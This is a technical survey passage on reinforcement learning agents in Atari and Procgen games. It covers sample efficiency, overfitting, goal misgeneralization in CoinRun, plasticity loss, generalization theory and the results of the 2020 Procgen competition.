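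Agent57 deals with the first problem by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It can deal with the second by using a higher discount factor. A penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value with γ = 0.99, but 90% with γ = 0.9999. No single choice suits every game, because too much exploration interferes with scoring and a very high discount factor makes learning unstable in many games. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies with different combinations of the two settings. A simple controller chooses among them based on their recent scores, which adapts the settings to each game.

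Agent57 surpassed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion to do so on Skiing, the last of the 57. At the console's 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of nonstop play, or 180,000 times as much practice as the human tester had.

The result also depends on Badia and colleagues' choice to report the highest average score that Agent57 reached at any point in training. Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had warned that this kind of scoring hides cases where an agent learns a game and then gets worse, and they recommended averaging scores over the last episodes of training instead.

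Later work greatly reduced the amount of play required. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which scored about 41,000 points in the game Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored only about 3,100 after a billion frames, although it reached 253,000 after 90 billion.

### Learning from two hours of play

Researchers use a separate test, Atari 100k, to measure how much an agent can learn from limited experience. The agent gets 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames. This comes to just under two hours of play, roughly the human tester's practice time. The test uses only 26 games, none of which require advanced exploration or memory, so it leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge.

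EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero published in 2021, was the first program to exceed average human performance with so little play. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") did the same in 2023 without MuZero's planning. It uses a much larger network than DQN and trains on each frame many more times. DQN updates its network once every four actions, while BBF at its best setting makes eight updates per action. This much reuse can make a network overfit to its earliest experiences, so BBF periodically resets some of its weights. It also trains the network to predict its own internal description of future screens, which gives it something to learn even when the score doesn't change.

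Researchers usually summarize Atari 100k results with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores. Chen and colleagues report that BBF scored 1.045, slightly above the human benchmark, but beat that benchmark on only 12 of the 26 games. Their own method scored 1.070 and beat it on 14 games, the most of any method in their comparison, which did not include EfficientZero.

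Extra computation can also replace some experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. With two updates per action, this raised the interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96 and took about eight times as much computing. Widening a single BBF network to a similar total size lowered the score to 0.72, so the gain did not come from size alone.

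By late 2026, the best of these agents could match the tester on a typical game after similar practice, but they did worse than the tester on nearly half of the games in this relatively easy selection. The tester also had a lifetime of earlier experience, while the agents' networks started with random weights.

### DreamerV3: the same settings for 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning algorithms often need expert tuning for a new kind of task. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, was meant to avoid this. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that DreamerV3, using a single configuration, outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks.

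DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions and what rewards will follow. Starting from situations it has encountered, it simulates sequences of actions in this model and adjusts its policy toward those with higher predicted returns. This lets it improve a great deal between real actions.

To use the same settings everywhere, DreamerV3 must handle rewards of very different sizes, which it does partly by compressing large numbers with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). This turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2, so the agent can still tell them apart, which a DQN agent cannot do.

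Its best-known achievement was collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier practice tasks. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground before reaching a diamond, and rewards along the way are rare. Minecraft also generates a new landscape for each episode, so the agent could not rely on a memorized route. But the items, recipes and goal were the same as in training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that a successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds by learning only from recorded play.

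DreamerV3 handles a broad range of tasks but is not the best at all of them. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Atari 100k, its interquartile mean score was 0.490, less than half of BBF's, and it beat the human benchmark on nine games.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule found by machine

People designed the update rules in DQN and DreamerV3. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that uses a computer to find the update rule and represents it as a neural network. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) explains that this "teacher" network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then outputs targets for the agent to move toward. During discovery, many agents learn from the teacher, and training adjusts the teacher so that the agents earn more reward.

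The first version, Disco57, came from training on the 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean on those same games was 13.86, or 1,386% of the human benchmark, higher than that of any earlier rule designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Disco57 also worked on Procgen, NetHack and Crafter, a small survival game, none of which were used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, came from 103 environments and performed better.

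"Unseen" here means only that the learning rule had not been trained on those environments. The researchers froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch in each one, so the agents had plenty of practice before their scores counted. Training the rule itself also took a lot of play. Gaspard estimates that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps across the Atari games.

Gaspard also tested Disco103 on six tasks with much smaller agents that took numbers instead of images as input. It beat DQN on two and lost on four. These conditions differ greatly from DeepMind's, but the results suggest that the rule's advantage may depend on the size and type of agent it trains.

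### What carries over from game to game

In all of these results, part of the system stays the same across games, but the network that plays each game learns it from scratch.

| System | Same for every game | Learned again for each game | Play on each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Algorithm and settings | Action values | 200 million frames |
| Agent57 | Algorithm and settings | Action values and choice of policy | Up to 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark |
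| BBF | Algorithm and settings | Action values | 400,000 frames |
| DreamerV3 | Algorithm and settings | World model and policy | Varies by task |
| DiscoRL | Learned update rule | Policy and predictions | 200 million steps in the Atari tests |

Some networks learn many games at once. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), for example, reports a human-normalized score of 110.4% on Atari 100k with one model, but that model also trained on the games used to test it.

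Experiments that make small changes to a familiar game give a first indication of how these agents cope with what they have not practiced.

### Changing the timing

The original Arcade Learning Environment had no randomness, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a list of button presses and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues showed that a program can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. Their program, the Brute, records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes. They then introduced *sticky actions*, which give the console a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This disrupts a memorized sequence, but a player that watches the screen can correct for it.

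| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its points in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. DQN had therefore learned to respond to what was on the screen. But Machado and colleagues measured these scores after training both programs with sticky actions, so the experiment does not show how DQN would perform after a change it had not trained on.

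Many researchers, but not all, have since adopted sticky actions, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), for instance, leaves them out of its Atari 100k test. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both DQN and an improved version called Rainbow, although Rainbow still scores higher than DQN.

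### Changing the game mode

Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN in unseen modes of four Atari games. They trained agents on each game's default mode for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, then tested them in other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on those other modes for the same number of frames.

| Game and mode | What changes | Agent trained on default mode | Agent trained on this mode |
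|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | Traffic is faster and heavier, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The player's shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks stay invisible until the ball hits one | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Hero, mode 1 | The game starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

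In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. "Go up and avoid the cars" is a good policy in every mode, and DQN scored 31.4 in the default one. Its score fell by half when some cars varied their speed. In mode 1, it almost never crossed the road and scored less than the 5.0 it would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout the game, regardless of the traffic.

As the agent trained longer on the default mode, its score in mode 1 rose at first and then fell. This is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a network becomes too specialized to its training data.

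Farebrother and colleagues tried two standard remedies, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. These raised the score from 0.2 to 5.8 in mode 1 of Freeway and from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4, but lowered it from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout.

The remedies helped much more when the agent could keep training. An agent first trained with them on Freeway's default mode scored 25.4 after another 50 million frames in mode 1, while a new agent scored 7.5 after 100 million frames in mode 1. The first agent had evidently learned something useful about crossing roads, but it needed more than nine days' worth of extra play to apply it to different traffic.

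## Why learned policies fail in unseen environments

The Freeway agent that stopped crossing the road when the traffic changed had learned something narrower than "go up and avoid the cars", but its score doesn't show what it had learned. Later experiments tested specific causes of such failures, usually by changing one feature of a game at a time.

Most of them train agents with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly plays many episodes with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely. Unlike DQN, it has no replay memory and learns only from recent play.

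### Reading the scoreboard

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, the player runs to the right while an on-screen timer counts up. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. They then mapped which parts of the screen most affected the agents' choices, and the maps highlighted the timer and the passing clouds.

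A Sonic level plays out the same way every time, so the timer reading indicates roughly where the agent is in the level. An agent can learn to jump at a certain second without recognizing the obstacle it is jumping over. To check this, Song and colleagues hid everything except the scoreboard, and an agent could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When they instead covered the scoreboard during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains were only about 10%, but the clouds and background textures could still mislead the agents.

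Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*. They describe what the agent sees as a mixture of features that mean the same thing in every level, such as enemies, and features that depend on the level, such as scenery. In a simple linear version of the problem with one training level, a policy gets the same return whatever share α of its information comes from the common features, with the remaining 1 − α coming from the level-specific ones. The training reward therefore doesn't favor the features that will still work in other levels.

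They also tested pure memorization by showing agents only the level-specific features, which made generalization impossible. A small convolutional network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, a deeper one could memorize two but not five, and the largest could not memorize even two. The larger networks therefore memorized less, which suggests that a network's design can give some protection against memorization, though this protection is limited. Song and colleagues trained 16 architectures on 100 levels of CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Most reached the maximum training score of 10, but their scores on new levels ranged from about 2.5 to 6.5.

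In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent would do in new levels, then added that prediction to PPO's training objective. They report that the resulting agents generalized better than those trained with ordinary PPO.

### Changing one visual detail at a time

Two Sonic levels differ in scenery, layout and enemies, so any of these differences could cause a low test score. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *KAGE-Bench* by using a simple platform game whose physics and rewards stay fixed while its appearance changes. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the settings in each pair differ in one visual feature. For each pair, they trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps.

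| What changes | Success in the training setting | Success in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness, hue or noise | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Color of the level layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| Look of the player's character | 76% | 60% |

These figures average the best result each agent reached at any point in training, so they probably understate the problem. With the filters on, agents still covered nearly 90% of their usual distance but rarely reached the finish. A script that always presses "right" and "jump" without looking at the screen finishes far more often, 59% of the time, although it loses many points for unnecessary jumps.

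Agents handled new backgrounds much better after training on more varied ones. Agents trained on a black background lost 92% of their success rate when the background turned purple. Those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% when tested on purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained on three detailed images lost nothing on a new image. Training on a single detailed image still limited the loss on another to 10%, perhaps because one such image already contains many colors and shapes.

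Researchers can also create variety by altering the images during training, a technique called *data augmentation*, but this works only if they know which details an agent can safely ignore. Combining random color changes with blanked-out patches improved on plain PPO in seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large gaps remained. Random cropping and resizing stopped the agents from learning the game. Cherepanov and colleagues think this is because an agent needs exact positions to judge distances and time its jumps.

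### When a fully visible level is effectively hidden

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a picture on the wall shows which. An agent has learned the correct door for every picture in its training levels. In a new level, it sees an unfamiliar picture. Given its training, there is a 60% chance that the picture means door A and a 40% chance that it means door B. The agent has five tries. A wrong door stays shut and looks the same as before.

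If the agent always opens the more likely door, it picks A five times and succeeds 60% of the time. If it chooses at random on each try, it fails only by picking the wrong door five times in a row, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With a memory, it could try A and then B, which always works within two tries.

Ordinary training produces the policy with the 60% success rate because the agent knows the correct door in every training level. The best policy in those levels is to open that door at once, since choosing at random would waste tries.

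Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) built a general theory around this effect in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an environment in which the agent can't see the whole state, as in a card game with hidden hands. The room with the picture is fully observable, because the picture shows the answer to anyone who can read it. But an agent that has seen too few pictures faces the same problem as if the answer were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, because the agent lacks knowledge rather than information on the screen.

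If D is the agent's training experience and M is an environment consistent with it, the expected test return is

J_test(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

The sum is over all possible environments M. P(M | D) is the probability that M is the real environment given the training experience D, and J_M(π) is the expected return of the policy π in M. A policy that maximizes this sum has to hedge between possible environments, which a policy trained to be perfect in known levels never learns to do.

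The best hedge generally uses memory, since each failed attempt is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to be random. Ghosh and colleagues show that if such an agent can keep guessing until it finds the prize, it should choose each option with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the option is correct. For the two doors, picking A about 55% of the time and B about 45% gives an average of 0.98 wrong guesses, compared with 1 for a coin flip and 0.4 for an agent with memory.

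The best action can even be one that is wrong in every possible environment. Suppose pulling one lever gains 1 point in environment X and loses 2 in environment Y, while a second lever does the reverse. If the two environments are equally likely, pulling either lever loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should therefore pull neither, even though pulling one of them is best in each environment. Combining the perfect policies for X and Y would never produce this behavior, because both always pull a lever.

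To test whether real agents fail this way, Ghosh and colleagues turned image recognition into a game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. It can guess up to 20 times and loses a point for each wrong guess. They trained DQN on 10,000 images. When it got a new image wrong, it repeated the same answer for all 20 guesses and lost 20 points. An agent that never repeats a wrong answer can lose at most nine. Both agents did equally well on the training images, but DQN did worse on new ones.

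As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues proposed LEEP, which trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels. It combines them by giving each action the highest probability any of the four assigns to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. An action that only one policy favors therefore remains possible. LEEP also penalizes each policy for differing too much from the combined policy.

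With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and about the same on a fourth. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than random play, while LEEP's did not. LEEP has no memory, so it can hedge only by randomizing its actions, and its score may depend on whether the tester samples those actions or always takes the most probable one.

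### Predicting the score can spoil the policy

PPO trains a *value function* alongside the policy. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation, and PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The policy and value function usually share most of one network.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing a network between the policy and the value function causes overfitting. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. The opening screens show the same situation in different colors, and the correct move in both is to go right. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. If the goal is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.99, the opening position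 is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9 in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1 in the long one.

The screen shows only part of the level, so the agent can't infer the level's length from the visible platforms and bombs. The network can predict the value accurately only by recognizing the level, for example by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one a long level. The policy uses the same internal features, so it can come to depend on the background too.

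Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels and found that the agents with better scores on new levels had less accurate value estimates. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because adding levels would make values harder to predict in any case.

Their tests of a remedy are better evidence. Giving the policy its own network doesn't work on its own, because the reward alone is too noisy for the network to learn useful features from images. Their method, DAAC, therefore also trains the policy network to predict the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would usually do. Going right at the start of Ninja has a similar advantage whether the level is long or short. A second version, IDAAC, also discourages the policy network from encoding which of two screens came earlier in an episode.

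The following scores cover all 16 Procgen games and are percentages of PPO's scores. PPG is an earlier method that uses separate policy and value networks and periodically trains the policy network to predict values too.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG scored highest on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on new ones. When Raileanu and Fergus made DAAC's policy network predict values instead of advantages, its test scores fell on the four games they tried. Both results suggest that making the policy network predict values harms the policy. IDAAC's extra step adds only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

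### Running past the coin

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the far right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

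Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so training can't separate them. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and algorithm. In a similar test, agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had evidently learned to follow color rather than shape.

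In CoinRun, the policy and the value function learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Removing the coin from the image made no clear difference to the value estimate.

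Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. Moving the coin in a few levels works much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

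The required amount of variety differs between games. In a maze with cheese near one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. The designer also has to notice that the goal coincides with something else, such as a location, before adding variety to remove the coincidence. The agent in *CoinRun* learned to pursue the coin without this step because it kept learning in the test levels, although it was not told its reward there. Its result therefore does not count as zero-shot generalization.

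### Losing the ability to learn

When a policy fails in a new environment, training it there can work poorly because networks tend to become worse at learning new things the longer they train. This effect is called *plasticity loss*.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a small grid world where agents collect blue jewels and avoid red ones. In one version, each of the ten training rounds replaced the previous 100 layouts with 100 new ones. A network that kept its weights between rounds eventually scored lower than one that started each round from scratch. The rules stayed the same and all the layouts came from the same generator, so the earlier training should have helped.

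In another version, the new layouts were added to the old ones. On the layouts it was practicing, the network that kept its weights did benefit from its earlier training, but it did worse on unseen layouts. Juliani and Ash also found plasticity loss in CoinRun.

The networks that lost the most plasticity tended to have larger weights and more "dead" units, whose output is stuck at zero. These are correlations, and the cause remains uncertain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., October 2026) states that researchers had still not clearly identified the mechanisms.

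The most effective remedy in Juliani and Ash's tests pulls every weight w slightly toward a fresh random value after each update:

w ← (1 − β) · w + β · w_random

With β set to one in a million, each pull is tiny, but a million updates would shrink an old weight to 37% of its size if training did nothing to maintain it. The method worked best with *layer normalization*, which keeps the signals inside the network within a standard range. Several remedies that had helped DQN-style agents failed here. Resetting only the last layer did not solve the problem, and plasticity injection did worse in the grid world than no remedy.

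Juliani and Ash also tried their remedy on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN made almost no progress. The agent sees one room at a time, so each new room it reaches changes the data it learns from. Agents with the remedy scored higher than those without it, which suggests that plasticity loss can hold back learning even within a single game that never changes.

### Why a fixed game hides the other failures

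The other failures cannot lower an agent's score if it is tested in exactly the environment it trained in. An agent that reads Sonic's timer does well as long as the level stays the same, and an agent that runs to the right always reaches the coin if the coin never moves. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the agent has learned the wrong thing.

Detailed value estimates are useful in a fixed game. In AlphaZero's shared network, features that apply only to chess do no harm because the network will never play anything else. Uncertainty about the environment also shrinks with practice, since the agent can try each option and see what happens. An opponent's cards in poker remain hidden, but they were hidden in training too, so the policy has learned to play without seeing them.

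As KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed, a game is fixed in this sense only if the opponents are fixed as well.

### How many training environments are enough

If the training and test levels come from the same source, statistical theory limits how large the generalization gap can be. Song and colleagues cite a bound for m training levels that holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap ≤ R_m + O(√(log(1/δ)/m))

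R_m measures how much the return of the available policies can depend on the particular levels drawn. It is zero if no policy is affected by level-specific features. The second term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of levels, so halving it takes four times as many levels. The bound does not cover the moved coin, because levels with the coin in the middle could never have appeared in training.

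A small gap is also of little use if finding a good policy takes too long. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021), Malik, Li and Ravikumar ask how similar environments must be for an agent to learn one policy for all of them in a reasonable amount of time. They consider games of H steps in which the total reward is between 0 and 1.

If the environments are nearly identical, training in one is enough. Suppose every action has the same effect in all of them, and the reward for any step differs by at most ξ. Then a policy's return over H steps can differ by at most ξ · H between environments. In a game of 100 steps with ξ = 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.01.

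Once the differences grow to around 1/H per step, the problem can become hopeless. Malik and colleagues prove that for some families of environments, any algorithm needs a number of queries on the order of

min(|A|^H, 2^d)

A query is trying one action in one state, |A| is the number of available actions, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and enough features, the figure is about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

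This holds even when each environment is easy to solve separately, one policy is optimal from the starting position in all of them, and the agent can sample environments without limit. Many different policies can be optimal in a single environment. Solving the environments one by one doesn't reveal which policy works in all of them, so adding more training environments can't help.

Malik and colleagues also give a condition under which learning is feasible. The shared policy must be nearly optimal from every state, including states that a good player would never reach, and each action must have the same, predictable effect in all the environments. An algorithm can then choose the policy one move at a time by averaging the value of each possible move over a sample of environments. To get within ε of the best average return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

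n = (H²/ε²) · log(2H|A|/δ)

environments for each move, assuming that the agent can estimate values accurately. For a game with eight moves and four actions, like the small grid with an exit, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 give n ≈ 46,000. This number is guaranteed to be enough, but far fewer might do.

The impossibility result also concerns specially constructed families of environments, and it does not show that any game people play is that hard. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many levels an agent needs for real games.

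## What Procgen measures: new levels of a known game

In 2018, OpenAI ran experiments of this kind on CoinRun, a game it had built for the purpose. A year later it extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

In CoinRun, the only reward is the coin at the far right of the level, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. An algorithm builds each level from one of about four billion seeds, so researchers can easily train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

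In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels played each of them more than 2,500 times on average, while the agent with no limit saw about two million levels. They ran the experiment with two networks, the small one from DQN and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved.

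| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| No limit | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. IMPALA needed 4,000 training levels to bring this gap below two percentage points, and the smaller network needed 16,000.

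Several standard remedies for overfitting helped agents trained on 500 levels, including penalizing large weights and covering random patches of the image with color. Making play more random helped more than any of these, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable. Combining several of the standard remedies was only slightly better than using one, so they may all address the same cause of overfitting.

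CoinRun was a fairly easy case. Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in random mazes, where an agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. Agents needed 64,000 training mazes to bring the gap below one percentage point.

### Sixteen games with one interface

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) combined CoinRun with 15 new games to cover a wider range of problems. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. In Heist, the player collects colored keys to open the locks that guard a gem. In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds while boulders fall through the tunnels it leaves behind. Several other games resemble arcade classics such as *Frogger*.

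In all 16 games, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel color image and has the same 15 actions, although some of these do nothing in some games. The generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core, which makes large experiments practical.

Researchers train a separate agent for each game, usually on one of two settings. For the "hard" setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours of GPU time per game. The "easy" setting, now more common, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about three hours. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, for instance, trains on the levels with seeds 0 to 199 and tests on levels from seed 200 onward. Even on the easy setting,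 an agent gets an average of 125,000 steps on each training level, which leaves plenty of opportunity to memorize it.

Besides the generalization gap, researchers report a normalized return. As with Atari scores, this converts each game's return R to a common scale so that they can average the results across games:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the best achievable score or an estimate of it. In two games it is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps. R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent with an average return of 8 gets (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. A normalized score of 0 in CoinRun therefore means finishing half the levels, which an agent can do without seeing the screen.

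### From 100 levels to 100,000

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps each. With small sets, the agents overfitted badly in almost every game. OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), states that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalized at all. In some games, closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels.

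In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order, as in Atari games, always starting on the same first level and moving to the next when they succeeded. In most games they got good at the first several levels but rarely made it past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents' scores collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which could not be seen from their training scores.

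Cobbe and colleagues compared the IMPALA network with versions two and four times as wide, the widest having about 16 times as many parameters. The wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that their larger networks memorized less than their smaller ones. DQN's network, which works well on Atari, almost completely failed to learn on Procgen.

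### Why more levels can raise the training score

In most of machine learning, a network fits its training data less well as the data set grows, since it has more to fit. In many Procgen games the training score falls at first but then rises again. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this in a harder version of CoinRun, in which agents explore large levels to collect many coins:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
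|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent can presumably memorize 100 levels but not 1,600. The later rise has to do with how agents get their data. A network learning to recognize photographs is given the right answer for each one, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find rewards. On a hard level, an untrained agent may never find any. If the training set also contains easy levels, the agent can learn to jump and dodge there, then use those skills to reach rewards on harder levels. Cobbe and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. It works only if skills carry over between training levels, so agents that memorize don't benefit.

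A test with single levels supports this explanation. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level on which random play almost never earns a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level still scored zero after 200 million steps, even though PPO can learn all eight games when it trains on many levels.

### The 2020 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2020 tested how well agents could play after much less training. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered. Teams submitted training code, and the organizers ran it on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one GPU. The games included four that no team had seen. In the generalization track, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 randomly chosen levels. The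 other track, which measured sample efficiency, did not limit the number of training levels.

| Entry | Score with 200 training levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner of both tracks) | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI's entry used phasic policy gradient (PPG). *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) introduced the method and found that it needed less experience to learn than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. TRI also shifted images at random during training and rescaled the rewards. MSRL took second place in the generalization track with ordinary PPO, a penalty on large weights and a careful search for good settings. Much of an apparent advance can therefore come from tuning a baseline well. Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, so learning quickly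 and generalizing well are partly separate abilities.

The organizers trained a new agent on each of the four hidden games. These games therefore tested whether the training code worked beyond the games its developers had tuned it on, not whether an agent could play a game it had not trained on.

### Better algorithms and better networks

Most later algorithms raised scores on some games far more than on others. Raileanu and Fergus compared several of them on new levels after 25 million training steps. The comparison included UCB-DrAC, which chooses image alterations automatically; PLR, which selects training levels to replay; and their own method, IDAAC, which keeps value prediction out of the policy network.

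| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | PLR | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 47.2 | 37.0 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 27.9 |

In BigFish, where the player grows by eating smaller fish, IDAAC scored 18.5, five times PPO's 3.7. On the normalized scale, though, IDAAC's score is only 0.45 and PPO's is 0.07. PPG did clearly better than IDAAC in StarPilot, a shooter, and all the methods did about equally well in FruitBot.

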